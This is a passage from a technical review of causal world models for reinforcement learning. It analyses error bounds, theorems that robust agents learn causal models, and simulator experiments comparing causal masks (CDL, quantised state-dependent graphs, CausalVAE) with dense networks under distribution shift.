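Extra spurious inputs increase the error. Suppose m inputs each copy the brake with their own independent noise, and the penalty equals the variance of that noise. Ridge regression gives each copy a weight of 1/(m + 2) and the brake 2/(m + 2). With ten copies, the brake keeps only a sixth of the weight, and if all the copies flip, the model predicts −0.67 instead of 1. The bound grows faster than the error. Zhu and colleagues' argument adds two thirds for every copy, which gives a bound of 6.7, four times the actual error of 1.7.

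Their second theorem carries the argument over to policy evaluation. It bounds the gap between a policy's value in the learned model and its value in the real system by

2√2 · R_max · √ε_π / (1 − γ)² + [γ · R_max · S_max / (2(1 − γ)²)] · [n_s ε_c + (1 + g_max) · λ_max · n_s(n_s + n_a) · ρ].

R_max and S_max are the largest reward and state value, γ is the discount factor, and n_s and n_a are the numbers of state and action variables. ε_π is the largest KL divergence between the candidate policy and the behaviour policy over all states. The quantity of interest is ρ, the density of spurious inputs, which is the number of spurious links in the model divided by the number of possible links. In the room with two doors and a clock, there are three state variables and one action, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 possible links, of which five are causal. If the other seven were all spurious in the log, a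 dense model would have ρ = 7/12, and a model with the correct graph would have ρ = 0.

This is the formal version of the case for causal models, and it is weaker than it looks.

The first term depends on the policies but not on the model, so it is the same with or without a graph. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 100, but the first term alone exceeds 100 once ε_π exceeds 0.0000125. If the behaviour policy chose between two actions with equal probability, a candidate policy that chose one of them 50.3 per cent of the time would already exceed that threshold. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about either kind of model for any serious policy shift.

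The second term has a subtler problem. Zhu and colleagues derive it by switching from the candidate policy to the behaviour policy in the real system, comparing the system with the model under that policy, and switching back to the candidate policy in the model. The comparison averages the model's errors over the situations that the *behaviour* policy visits, where the wipers still track the brake and a model that uses them is off by only λε. Zhu and colleagues use the worst-case error instead. This gives a valid upper bound, but a smaller upper bound for causal models doesn't prove that their errors are smaller. Using the worst case also obscures where the large errors arise, because a dense model goes wrong when a new policy breaks the correlation, and the proof counts that error in the first term.

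The proofs also cover only linear models and assume that the spurious inputs are independent of the causal ones outside the biased log. That assumption is often false for physical variables. For example, a car's wiper use and braking are correlated where it rains often. The bound has no term for a missing cause because the model is assumed to include all the true ones. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they take the true graph as given, while their algorithm, FOCUS, has to learn it from data.

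They also describe a setting in which the theorem gives a causal model no advantage. Robot simulators often run many small physics steps between two recorded states. Over those steps, influence spreads from joint to joint until almost every variable at time t affects almost every variable at time t+1. The correct graph is then nearly complete, ρ is close to zero for the dense model too, and the two kinds of model are the same.

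The best argument for causal models may not need an error bound. A rooster's crow predicts sunrise without error as long as nobody interferes with the rooster. A planner that mistook the crow for a cause would try to make the sun rise by making the rooster crow. Even a very small average prediction error on logged data doesn't rule out this kind of mistake.

### Reconstructing a causal model from an agent's choices

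Zhu and colleagues try to show that a causal model is enough for good predictions under shift. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a converse in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, that an agent that copes with a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model, whatever its architecture or training.

In their setting, a system consists of variables with finitely many values, linked by a causal graph that includes all common causes. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given its parents' values. An agent observes some of the variables, or none, and makes one decision. A known utility function scores the result. The agent's regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own policy.

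The shifts are local interventions. A local intervention takes whatever value a variable would have had and maps it to another by a fixed rule f:

P(v | parents; σ) = sum of P(v′ | parents) over all v′ with f(v′) = v.

An intervention can, for example, set a variable to a constant, add 2 to it, or swap true and false. The change may not depend on other variables. Otherwise, an intervention could make a cause depend on its own effect, and ruling this out would require knowing the graph in advance. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, which apply one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent is told which shift has occurred but cannot retrain.

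They make two main assumptions:

1. The decision doesn't influence anything that goes on to influence the utility. This holds for a weather forecaster but not for a driver.
2. No single policy is best under every distribution of the variables. Otherwise an agent could be robust without knowing anything.

Under these conditions, the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the graph and the probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility. The theorem holds for "almost all" systems, meaning exceptions require an exact coincidence in the parameters. One exception is a variable that changes only the variance of an outcome when the utility depends only on the outcome's average, because that variable never affects the best decision.

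*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) shows how the proof works with a numerical example, which can be read as a forecast of road conditions. If a lorry grits the road overnight, the road is clear in the morning with probability 0.7, and otherwise with probability 0.1. An agent forecasts "clear" or "icy" and scores 1 if it is right. An observer knows the scoring rule but neither probability, and can only ask what the agent would forecast under different interventions.

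The observer proposes a mixture in which the lorry grits the road with probability q, and otherwise somebody hoses it down, which guarantees ice. If p is the unknown chance that a gritted road is clear, the forecast "clear" is right with probability pq and "icy" with probability 1 − pq. An optimal agent changes its forecast where the two are equal, at q = 1/(2p). The observer varies q, finds the switch at 5/7, and calculates that p = 0.7. For the ungritted road, the observer mixes in a guaranteed clear road instead, finds the switch at 5/9, and calculates a 0.9 chance of ice. Gritting raises the chance of a clear road from 0.1 to 0.7, so it is a cause of the road's condition.

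The full proof repeats this for every variable. If the observer fixes all the variables except one, the free variable depends only on its parents, and changing the fixed values one at a time shows which variables are its parents. The procedure starts with the direct causes of the utility and works upstream, using the probabilities it has already found.

Real agents aren't optimal, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. If regret is at most δ under every shift, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the road example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 can switch slightly too early or too late, and the observer's estimate of 0.7 can be anywhere between 0.67 and 0.74. If gritting only raised the chance of a clear road from 0.68 to 0.70, the observer couldn't tell that it had any effect. The reconstructed graph may therefore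 omit arrows for weak effects.

The easier direction also holds. Given an approximately correct causal model, one can find policies whose regret is proportional to the model's error. Achieving low regret under all these shifts therefore requires the same information as building an accurate causal model.

If a training method can turn a log into an agent that is robust to all local interventions, the log must contain enough information to identify the causal model, because anyone could recover that model by running the method and querying the agent. In the cup example, the first operator's log doesn't determine how well each grip works when a planner chooses it. Without correct assumptions from elsewhere, training on that log can't produce an agent that is reliable under every such shift, however large the network. Transition models have one advantage here, because the order of events in time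 determines the direction of the causal arrows.

Richens and Everitt note that selection bias isn't naturally an intervention on the system, so their theorem doesn't cover shifts caused by selective recording.

### Decisions that influence the system

The first assumption rules out nearly every use of a transition model, because a robot's actions affect its future states. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop it, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) did so in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. In their version of the road example, the decision also affects the first variable, as it would if a forecast of ice made the council send out the lorry. An intervention that fixes whether the lorry goes out removes this effect, so the same arithmetic still works.

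This result requires more assumptions. The observer must know which variables exist, the utility function, the arrows connected to the decision, and the probability tables for the variables that the decision directly affects. The last requirement is awkward for a transition model because it assumes knowledge of the direct effects of actions, which the model has to learn.

For sequential problems, Ceriscioli and Mohan largely avoid this by looking at two time steps together. They treat the earlier action as an ordinary variable that follows a fixed policy, and query the agent about the later one. The algorithm then recovers the tables for the earlier action's effects on the next state as it does any other unknown tables. The observer only needs to know in advance what an action affects within its own time step. Multiplying the tables together gives the transition law.

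This works for discrete variables and for dynamics that don't change over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a farm's irrigation system, which has no visible effect on the soil in the rainy season. An observer who questioned the agent about two rainy days would conclude that irrigation doesn't affect soil moisture.

The result concerns what can be learned in principle from an agent's behaviour. It isn't a practical way to get a model, because the running time grows exponentially with the number of variables and the agent must be optimal under every mixture of interventions. The workshop paper describes the case of agents with some regret as ongoing work.

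### Varying the goal instead of the system

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem about a single system that never shifts. Here the agent sees the full state and can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. If it achieves every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, its policy determines the transition law with an error of at most

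√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true transition probability.

The proof again relies on finding a switching point. To find out how often a firm grip lifts a cup, the observer lets the agent choose between two goals: at most k successes in a hundred attempts, or more than k. The agent's first action signals its choice. The k at which the agent switches goals is roughly the number of successes it should expect. For a transition with a probability of 0.4 and goals 101 steps deep, the error is at most 0.07 for an optimal agent and 0.10 for one that succeeds half as often as it could.

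Richens and colleagues prove, however, that if an optimal agent only ever aims for the immediate next state, its policy gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. The agent can know which action is most likely to reach a state without knowing how likely that action is to succeed.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and agents that see only part of the state. An agent that randomises must still learn the dynamics, though the model an observer can extract from it is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller class of goals is enough.

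These two results recover P(s' | s, a), which a dense transition model can represent as well as a causal one. They show that a capable agent with no explicit world model still has the information needed to build one, but not that the agent would still perform well if the dynamics changed.

### What the theorems imply for black-box networks

Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to any architecture. If a dense network met the regret condition, an observer could reconstruct the causal model from it, even though nobody had given it a graph. The theorem leaves open how robust agents should learn the causal model, so it is not in itself a reason to build causal graphs into transition models.

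The theorem also doesn't show how agents store that knowledge. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects to the phrase "world model" for this reason. The reconstruction uses only the agent's answers, so the agent may have no separate representation of the system that it consults when deciding. The post compares this to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in economics, which derives a utility function from a person's consistent choices between gambles without showing that the person calculates with one.

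The objection is right, but for most purposes in this field it doesn't matter much. A planner needs correct answers about interventions, and a network that gives them is useful no matter where it stores the information. Structure matters more to someone who wants to inspect the model or retrain one mechanism without changing the rest. Some evidence suggests that networks can develop such structure without being designed for it. Richens and Everitt cite a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had an internal representation of the board, and when researchers edited that representation, its predictions changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution.

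The post also objects that the agent in the theorem is told what has changed, while real agents have to find out through their sensors. Richens and Everitt have a good answer, which is that coping with an unannounced shift is at least as hard as coping with an announced one, and so requires at least the same knowledge.

The size of the set of shifts is a more serious limitation. The proof uses interventions on every variable upstream of the utility, and every mixture of those interventions. Few machines will face such a wide range of shifts. If the only shift a car faces is a driver who runs the wipers on dry days, its model needs to ignore the wipers but can be wrong about much else. Richens and Everitt expect that the fewer shifts an agent is robust to, the less of the causal model it has learned. In the anchor regression example, mild shifts didn't favour the causal coefficient either.

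So the theory allows a dense network to learn the right law from sufficiently varied data, and *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports a case of this. When models with and without a causal graph were trained on matched data and given the full state, the graph had no direct effect, and the model without one did equally well outside the training distribution. When the models were given only part of the state, the graph limited the spread of errors. The correct mask made no difference under policy shift, as expected if the recorded state is complete, and it helped most when the joint distribution of the state variables changed.

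## Simulator experiments comparing causal graphs with dense networks

A simulator's code contains the true causal graph, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right arrows and whether those arrows improve predictions after a shift. Wang and colleagues checked both for Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), which is built around the leave-one-out test described earlier.

### How Causal Dynamics Learning builds a graph

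CDL relies on five assumptions:

1. Variables are conditionally independent exactly when the graph separates them. This rules out influences that cancel each other by coincidence.
2. The recorded state is complete and Markov.
3. Every variable affects its own next value.
4. Variables don't affect each other within a time step or backwards in time.
5. Once the current state and action are fixed, the next-step variables are independent of each other.

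Under these assumptions, one leave-one-out test settles each possible arrow. CDL measures the result with the conditional mutual information,

CMI_ij = E[log p(s'_j | s, a) − log p(s'_j | s without s_i, a)],

which is the average drop in log-likelihood when the model loses input i. If the drop exceeds a small threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.02, CDL draws the arrow from i to j.

Wang and colleagues note that the fourth assumption excludes redundant variables, such as a robot arm's joint angles listed alongside the position of its hand. If the angles and the position can each be calculated from the other, removing either one loses no information, so the test would delete both.

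CDL estimates the CMIs with one network per predicted variable, instead of a separate model for each pair of variables. Within each network, every input has its own small function that turns it into a list of 64 or 128 numbers. The network takes the largest number in each position across all the inputs and predicts from the resulting list. To leave an input out, CDL sets its numbers to minus infinity, so they are never the largest. The same network can therefore predict from all the inputs, from all but one, or from only the parents found so far. Training maximises the sum of the log-likelihoods of these three predictions, and CDL then estimates the CMIs on a held-out tenth of the data.

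CDL can also choose what data to gather. It trains an exploring agent with the reward

r = tanh(τ · Σ_j [log p(s'_j | s, a) − log p(s'_j | parents found so far)]),

where τ is a scaling factor. The reward is high where the full set of inputs predicts better than the current graph, which suggests that an arrow is missing. A more common approach, curiosity, rewards any large prediction error. In Wang and colleagues' robot simulation, the curious agent kept moving a cube around because a moving cube is hard to predict, and it neglected the collisions that would have revealed new arrows. The difference in results was small, however. The graphs were 90.2 per cent accurate with CDL's reward, 88.9 per cent with curiosity and 89.1 per cent when the agent chose among its skills at random.

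CDL also uses the finished graph to drop variables that the planner can ignore. These are variables that actions can't influence and that don't affect any variable that actions can influence, such as the clock in the room with two doors.

### How accurate the graphs were

Wang and colleagues used two main systems. The chemical system has ten objects, each with a position and one of five colours. An action recolours one object, and that object's descendants in a hidden graph then change colour. The manipulation system has a robot arm, a movable cube, a fixed cube, a cube that drifts at random, and three drifting markers that nothing can touch. The rival method in the table learns its mask directly, with a penalty on the number of arrows.

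| System | Graph accuracy, CDL | Graph accuracy, rival | True arrows that CDL found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, collider graph | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Chemical, chain graph | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99% |
| Chemical, full graph | 99.1% | 97.7% | 92% |
| Manipulation | 90.2% | 84.4% | 61% |

The 90.2 per cent accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because it includes arrows that are correctly absent. The manipulation system has 552 possible arrows, and the published scores imply that about 135 are real, so a graph with no arrows would be about 75 per cent accurate. CDL rarely drew a false arrow, but it missed almost two in five of the true ones.

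Many of the missing arrows ran from the fixed and drifting cubes, which matter only when something bumps into them. Wang and colleagues attribute the missing arrows to how rarely this happens. CMI is an average over all steps, so a rare effect can fall below the threshold. Suppose that leaving out the fixed cube's position lowers the log-likelihood by 1 during a collision and by nothing otherwise. If collisions take up one step in 200, the average drop is 0.005, which is below a threshold of 0.01. A model without that arrow cannot predict that the cube will stop the robot's hand. This lowers average accuracy only slightly, but a planner using the model could fail every time the hand has to reach past the cube.

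The absolute scores are also optimistic, because for each run Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that best matched the true graph, which a user wouldn't have. They did the same for the rival method, so the comparison is fair. On a measure that needs no threshold and checks only whether true arrows rank above false ones, the rival method scored higher in the manipulation system, 0.89 to 0.81. Each figure is an average over three runs.

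The chain graph is easier than its name suggests. An object with a single parent changes colour only when the action recolours it or when its parent changes. When the parent changes, the object's new colour depends on the parent's new colour, not on the old colour that the model receives. The true transition graph for the chain therefore has no arrows between different objects. The cascade of colour changes within a single step also breaks CDL's fourth assumption, but this does little harm when each colour is scored separately.

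### What the prediction test changed

CDL and the dense networks predicted about equally well on states like those in training. Wang and colleagues then moved the objects in the chemical system and the markers in the manipulation system to positions the models had never seen. CDL's accuracy barely changed, while the dense models lost 60 to 90 per cent of theirs in some of the more complex settings.

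Wang and colleagues scored predictions only for variables that don't depend on the ones they had changed, and they point out that ideal predictions would stay the same. A correct mask ignores this shift by design because it blocks the changed inputs, as in the wiper example. The experiment is good evidence that dense networks learn to depend on irrelevant inputs, and that this can ruin their predictions. It does not test what happens when a real cause takes an unfamiliar value.

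The size of the shift matters too. In the chemical system, positions were drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 in training and 1,000 in testing. A working sensor would rarely produce such extreme readings, and clipping each input to its training range might have protected the dense models with almost no downside. One dense model, a graph neural network, did about as well as CDL when the test standard deviation was reduced to 100 for the collider graph and 10 for the other two graphs.

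The manipulation result is more convincing. The markers normally stay within 0.5 of the table's centre along its length, and a standard deviation of only 1 was enough to degrade the dense models severely. The test showed that CDL also depends on getting the graph right. One of its three runs had wrongly kept an arrow from a marker, and that run's predictions got slightly worse.

CDL's advantage carried over to control. Wang and colleagues froze each dynamics model, learned a reward predictor for each of four tasks, and planned with both. CDL's planner earned the most reward on unfamiliar states. It also needed less data than the others to learn to lift and stack cubes, because it could leave out the markers, but the difference was less clear on the two easier tasks.

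Another benchmark has five objects of different weights on a five-by-five grid, where heavier objects can push lighter ones. Its designers had described a causal graph with arrows only from heavier objects to lighter ones. Wang and colleagues noticed that a light object against the wall also blocks a heavier one, so every object's position depends on every other's. CDL correctly learned this complete graph, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it has no advantage over a dense model in this case.

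### Whether physical dynamics are sparse

The value of a causal mask depends on how often real systems resemble the robot among its markers rather than the crowded grid. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, measured this for eight standard robot-control tasks from a suite called MuJoCo Playground. Its simulator is differentiable, so they could compute the Jacobian of the true dynamics, which is the table of derivatives

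∂s'_j / ∂s_i.

If variable i has no direct effect on variable j, this entry is zero in every state. Pandaram and colleagues recorded a million steps per task from trained agents and counted the entries that were always zero.

| Task | State variables | State entries that were always zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 8 | 0 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 0 |
| Finger, spinning an object | 6 | 0 |
| Finger, turning an object | 6 | 0 |
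| Running cheetah | 18 | 17 (5.25%) |
| Walker | 18 | 17 (5.25%) |
| Swimmer | 16 | 30 (11.72%) |
| Reacher | 4 | 3 (18.75%) |

The actions had no such zeros in any task, so every action affected every state variable at some point. These counts are upper limits on the number of missing arrows, because an entry that was zero throughout the recordings might be nonzero elsewhere.

The few zeros probably appear because the robot's absolute location doesn't affect its other variables. If the ground is the same everywhere, a cheetah's horizontal position affects only its own next value, which gives 17 zeros among 18 variables. The swimmer moves in two dimensions, and its two position coordinates don't affect the other 15 variables, which gives 30 zeros. A single mask for all states could then remove only the robot's absolute location. That would help if the robot travelled further than it had in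 training, but an engineer could get the same benefit by deleting the location coordinates by hand.

Many other entries in the Jacobian were zero only some of the time, and which ones were zero depended on physical contact. When the finger touched the object, more variables affected each other than when the object spun freely. In the ball-and-cup task, the Jacobian had many zeros while the string was slack and few once it pulled tight. In most tasks, an entry that became zero stayed zero for fewer than 50 steps on average, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

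Pandaram and colleagues also trained ordinary dense networks on these data, with 15 random seeds. The networks' Jacobians had several orders of magnitude fewer near-zero entries than the true Jacobians, which supports Wang and colleagues' view that dense training doesn't remove unnecessary dependencies. But adding the true Jacobian to the training objective made the networks sparser without significantly improving their accuracy. A general penalty on all the derivatives made predictions worse. The test data came from the same agents as the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sparser networks would have predicted better under distribution shift.

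The study's cut-off for zero and its choice of tasks make dynamics look denser than a modeller might find them. The cut-off was 10⁻¹⁵, so even a negligible influence counted as an arrow, although a model could drop it with little loss of accuracy. The tasks also involve a single mechanism, sometimes with one object, and the parts of a jointed body naturally affect each other. The dynamics of a kitchen full of separate objects should be much sparser. The time between records also matters because influence spreads from joint to joint, as Zhu and colleagues warned. Sparsity therefore needs to be checked for each system and sampling rate, and these results make it a poor default assumption for a single robot body.

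### Graphs that change with the state

If arrows appear and disappear with contact, a single graph for all states has to include every arrow that is ever active. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a door that opens when pushed only if it is unlocked. A graph learned from both locked and unlocked doors includes the arrow from pushing to opening, which is wrong whenever the door is locked. The natural response to Pandaram and colleagues is to learn several graphs and switch between them.

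Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, built such a model. It makes a prediction in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the current state and action into a vector.
2. The program replaces this vector with the nearest of 16 learned vectors, called codes.
3. A decoder turns the code into a mask of ones and zeros, which is the causal graph for that kind of situation.
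4. The dynamics network predicts the next state using only the inputs that the mask lets through.

Training adjusts all the parts together, rewarding accurate predictions, slightly penalising each arrow, and pulling the encoder's vectors and the codes towards each other. The penalty favours grouping situations that share a sparse graph. Hwang and colleagues prove that the best-scoring solution recovers the true graph for each group, and also finds the right groups if there are at least as many codes as distinct graphs. Like the guarantees for other neural methods, this one applies only to the best-scoring solution, which gradient descent may not reach.

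Hwang and colleagues tested the model on a modified chemical system. When the first object, the root, is red, each of the other objects depends on the root and on no other object. Otherwise, the full graph applies. During testing, the root was always red, and they corrupted the readings of two, four or six other objects. The table gives the accuracy of predictions for the uncorrupted objects, averaged over eight runs. Guessing would score 20 per cent.

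| Model | No corruption | Two objects | Four objects | Six objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 88% | 31% | 30% | 32% |
| CDL | 89% | 36% | 36% | 42% |
| True graph, one for all states | 90% | 34% | 36% | 42% |
| Separate graph for each sample | 90% | 42% | 37% | 42% |
| Hwang and colleagues' model | 89% | 66% | 58% | 49% |

The third row matters most to the argument for causal models. Even the correct graph gave little protection, because nearly every object in this system affects the others in *some* state. The model therefore kept using the corrupted readings when they no longer mattered. The true causal graph is not enough if it covers too many situations at once.

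The state-dependent model did much better, but it still lost 23 percentage points with two corrupted objects and 40 with six, possibly because the encoder also receives the corrupted readings and may pick the wrong code, and so apply the wrong mask. Hwang and colleagues inspected a version with four codes and two corrupted objects, and it still assigned most samples correctly. They did not report the same check with six. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points in the two-object test.

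Their other system was a robot arm that reaches for a moving ball near a box. The box attracts the ball only if both are magnetic. In the test, the box stood in an unfamiliar place, but one of the two objects was not magnetic, so the box's position should have made no difference. All the main models earned a reward of about 8.5 in training. Test rewards were 0.9 for the dense network, 1.0 for the model with the true global graph, 1.1 for CDL and 4.8 (standard deviation 3.0) for Hwang and colleagues' model.

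Zhao and colleagues extended this design. They call each kind of situation a meta state, and the whole collection of graphs a meta-causal graph. Their agent earns a reward for visiting situations where the model is unsure which arrows exist. It then checks an arrow by setting one variable to a new value and comparing the model's predictions for another variable with and without the intervention:

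Δ_ij = log P(s'_j | s, do(s_i = x)) − log P(s'_j | s).

If Δ_ij is positive, training raises the estimated probability of an arrow from i to j, and if it is negative, training lowers it.

In the test with two corrupted objects, their model was 63.2 per cent accurate, compared with 57.8 per cent for their run of Hwang and colleagues' model. The standard deviations over eight runs were 14 and 10 points, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. Hwang and colleagues had also reported a higher figure for their own model, 66.4 per cent, on what appears to be the same test. The gains in the five other versions of the test were between 1 and 2.4 points. Removing the intervention checks lowered accuracy to 48.3 per cent in the test with two corrupted objects but made almost no difference in the version where the objects form a chain.

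State-dependent graphs outperform both dense networks and single graphs in both papers, but the added benefit of active intervention is uncertain. Intervening is also much easier in a simulator, where a program can set any variable directly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real agents can't reach some states and that interventions use resources.

### When the mechanism itself changes

The tests so far changed irrelevant inputs but not the system's dynamics. A mechanism shift, such as a longer and heavier pole, can change the parameters of a causal graph without changing its edges, so a model with the correct graph and the old parameters will still make errors.

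In *CausalNav*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart using 4,096 interactions, then multiplied the pole's length and mass by 1.5 and tested the controller without retraining it. Alongside the policy, the program learned a transition model in which each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the current variables, their pairwise products and an effect of the action. A penalty on the weights favoured sparse graphs. A planner used this model to simulate simple sequences of actions and guide the policy.

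Across ten seeds, the learned graphs had an average F1 score of 0.59. (F1 combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that are found.) The learned graphs had 6.8 arrows on average, while the true graph has five. Zhang and colleagues compared each seed's F1 score with its controller's gain over a reference controller. The correlation was −0.15 (p = 0.67) on the original pole and −0.18 on the heavier one. One-step prediction error had a positive correlation of 0.71 with the gain on the original pole, so seeds with less accurate models tended to gain more.

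The paper concludes that a model's accuracy did not predict its usefulness for control in this setting. The design can't support a much broader conclusion, because the model had no way to be useful. The planner's advice must pass three gates, one of which lets it through only if the planner and the policy already prefer the same action. The advice then adds weight to an action that is already ranked first. The controller always takes the top-ranked action in testing, so the planner never changed the controller's choice, and the returns would have been the same however accurate the graph was.

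The gains must therefore have another source. Zhang and colleagues agree and point to the policy, which averages three networks, while the reference controller has one. The correlation with F1 compares graph quality with a quantity that the graph could not affect. Ten seeds would also be too few to detect a moderate relationship, because a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

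The shift was mild as well. CausalNav's average return fell from 372 to 367. Among the nine other controllers, the largest drop was 30 points and one improved slightly, while returns for the same method typically varied by more than 100 points between seeds. Because the shift hurt hardly any of the methods, the experiment can't show which ones are robust to it.

Zhang and colleagues also use a swinging pendulum to argue that a controller should be able to ignore its model. One of the gates, a reliability check based on prediction error, blocked the planner on all ten seeds. In earlier development runs, forcing the controller to use the planner's advice had lowered the return by 54 points on the original pendulum and 34 on a heavier, longer one. These losses support the recommendation, but the experiment is weaker evidence on whether prediction error can reveal a bad model. The program switches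 the transition model off for any task with more than two actions, and the pendulum has five, so it never trained a transition model in the reported pendulum runs. The planner could also try only three simple patterns of action, which may not be enough to swing a pendulum upright even with perfect predictions.

### Graph quality and data quality

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* gives a more informative test of whether better graphs lead to better predictions, because its masks do affect the output. The data come from groups of two to four agents that have to coordinate, for example to pass each other in a narrow corridor. The demonstrators mostly follow an expert policy, but with probability σ they draw an action from an independent random process:

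P(a | s) = (1 − σ) · π_expert(a | s) + σ · ζ(a).

As σ increased and actions became more varied, the learned graphs became more accurate and the models' errors under unfamiliar policies fell, by up to two orders of magnitude when the new policy was adversarial. Across 1,240 trained models, more accurate graphs therefore went with better predictions, but this relationship disappeared among models trained with the same σ. The more varied actions had improved both the graphs and the predictions, and the graphs were not responsible for the better predictions.

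This result fits what theory predicts for policy shift when the recorded state is complete. It also suggests caution about studies that find a correlation between graph accuracy and robustness without holding the data fixed. A deliberately corrupted mask did worse than no mask, so using a graph of doubtful quality can do more harm than good.

### Causal layers in models that learn from images

The methods above all start from a list of variables, whereas Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, add a causal layer to models that learn from images. An encoder compresses the image into a set of vectors, each intended to represent one object. The causal layer maps these vectors to factors connected by a learned graph without cycles, then maps the factors back to vectors. A transition network uses the resulting vectors and the action to predict the next set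 of vectors.

Ding and colleagues train the model in three stages. They first train the encoder and transition network as an ordinary world model. They then freeze both and train the causal layer. Finally, they freeze the encoder and the causal layer and retune the transition network.

The researchers test a model's response to interventions by changing one variable in the simulator, such as the velocity of a body, and rerunning the step. The model must then pick the correct outcome from a set of candidates. In a simulation of three bodies under gravity, adding the causal layer to eight different world models raised the share of correct first choices by an average of 102.5 per cent. For one graph neural network, the share rose from 11 to 41 per cent.

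These gains are large, but the causal graph may not have produced them. Ding and colleagues train the causal layer on the simulator's true state where it is available. The ordinary training objectives don't include that information, so some of the improvement could come from the extra labels. Their proof that the method finds the right graph assumes that the learned factors match the true state exactly.

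Unlike the graph in CDL, this one connects factors at a single moment, and the transition network that follows is still dense and can use every factor to predict every other. The graph is also an odd fit for gravity, because each of the three bodies pulls on the other two and a graph without cycles can't include arrows in both directions. A comparison with a layer of the same size, trained on the same labels but without the graph, would show how much the causal structure contributes.

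### Known variables, small systems and chosen shifts

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers either gave the model the right variables or used the simulator's true state to help it find them. CDL had to learn a graph for at most 30 state variables, and the cart and pole have four. Results often differed widely from run to run, but Wang and colleagues averaged over three runs, Hwang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues over eight, and Zhang and colleagues over ten.

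The researchers tested their methods on shifts they chose themselves. Wang and colleagues changed variables that had no effect on the predictions they scored, and Hwang and colleagues corrupted objects that no longer mattered in the situation they tested. A model with the correct mask for the situation ignores these inputs, so the experiments mainly measure how well each method finds the mask and how badly dense networks do without one. Both measurements are useful because irrelevant inputs do change in practice. For example, a robot may see its markers in places where they never appeared during training.

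A harder test would move a true cause outside its training range, for example by placing the movable cube where the robot had never handled it. A mask can't directly help with this, because it has to let the true cause through. The closest experiment here, from *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, moved agents trained with a partial view of a two-door room to a stretched version of it. The masked model's error was about 0.49 times the unmasked model's in positions that had occurred in training, and 0.84 times in entirely new positions.

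## Experiments on data gathered by a single policy

A causal mask removes irrelevant inputs, so it has nothing to remove when two real causes always move together. Logs from a single policy often have this problem because the policy ties the action to the state. In the ball example from Chen and colleagues, this is the only problem, since the log records every relevant variable, leaving no hidden confounder, and nobody has deleted any records.

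### Three rules that fit one log

The controller pushes the ball with a force of a = (62.5 − y)/15 + ε, where ε is a little random noise. The true rule is y' = y + a, plus some randomness in the ball's own motion. Now consider the family of rules

y' = y + a + λ · (62.5 − y − 15a).

The bracket equals −15ε, so it is zero whenever the controller follows its formula exactly. Setting λ = 0 gives the true rule. With λ = 1 the position cancels out, leaving y' = 62.5 − 14a. With λ = 1/15 the push cancels out, leaving a rule that predicts from position alone. When the ball is at y = 60, the controller's usual push is 0.17.

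| Rule | Prediction for the usual push (0.17) | Prediction for a push of 1.17 |
|---|---|---|
| True rule (λ = 0) | 60.17 | 61.17 |
| Ignores the push (λ = 1/15) | 60.17 | 60.17 |
| Ignores the position (λ = 1) | 60.17 | 46.17 |

A causal graph doesn't determine which rule is right. Position and push both cause the next position, so the correct graph keeps both inputs and allows any value of λ. Learning the graph from the log could make things worse, because a penalty on the number of arrows favours the wrong rules, which each need only one input, over the true rule, which needs two. The leave-one-out test that Wang and colleagues use might remove the push as an input, because a model without it is off by only ε.

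Only better overlap would settle it, in the form of more records of harder and softer pushes from the same position.

Recent world models appear to ignore the action. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on expert runs of Push-T, in which an agent pushes a block to a target. Experts far from the block nearly always move towards it, and in those regions the trained model responded less to changes in the action. The model also performed poorly on Avoid-T, where the agent has to keep away from the block. The training data covered the individual positions and actions, but many of the combinations were rare. Across eight such variants of four standard tasks, Nam and colleagues found failures in every family of models they tried. Predictors that received the true state instead of images also got worse, so errors in processing images can't be the whole explanation.

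### Reweighting the log

Statisticians who estimate the effects of medical treatments have a standard remedy for biased action choice, called inverse-propensity weighting. The propensity μ(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy chooses action a in state s. The analyst estimates it from the log and then minimises

average of loss(s, a, s') / μ̂(a | s),

where μ̂ is the estimate. A push that the controller makes one time in a hundred counts ten times as much as one it makes one time in ten. The weighted log then resembles one in which somebody chose the pushes uniformly at random.

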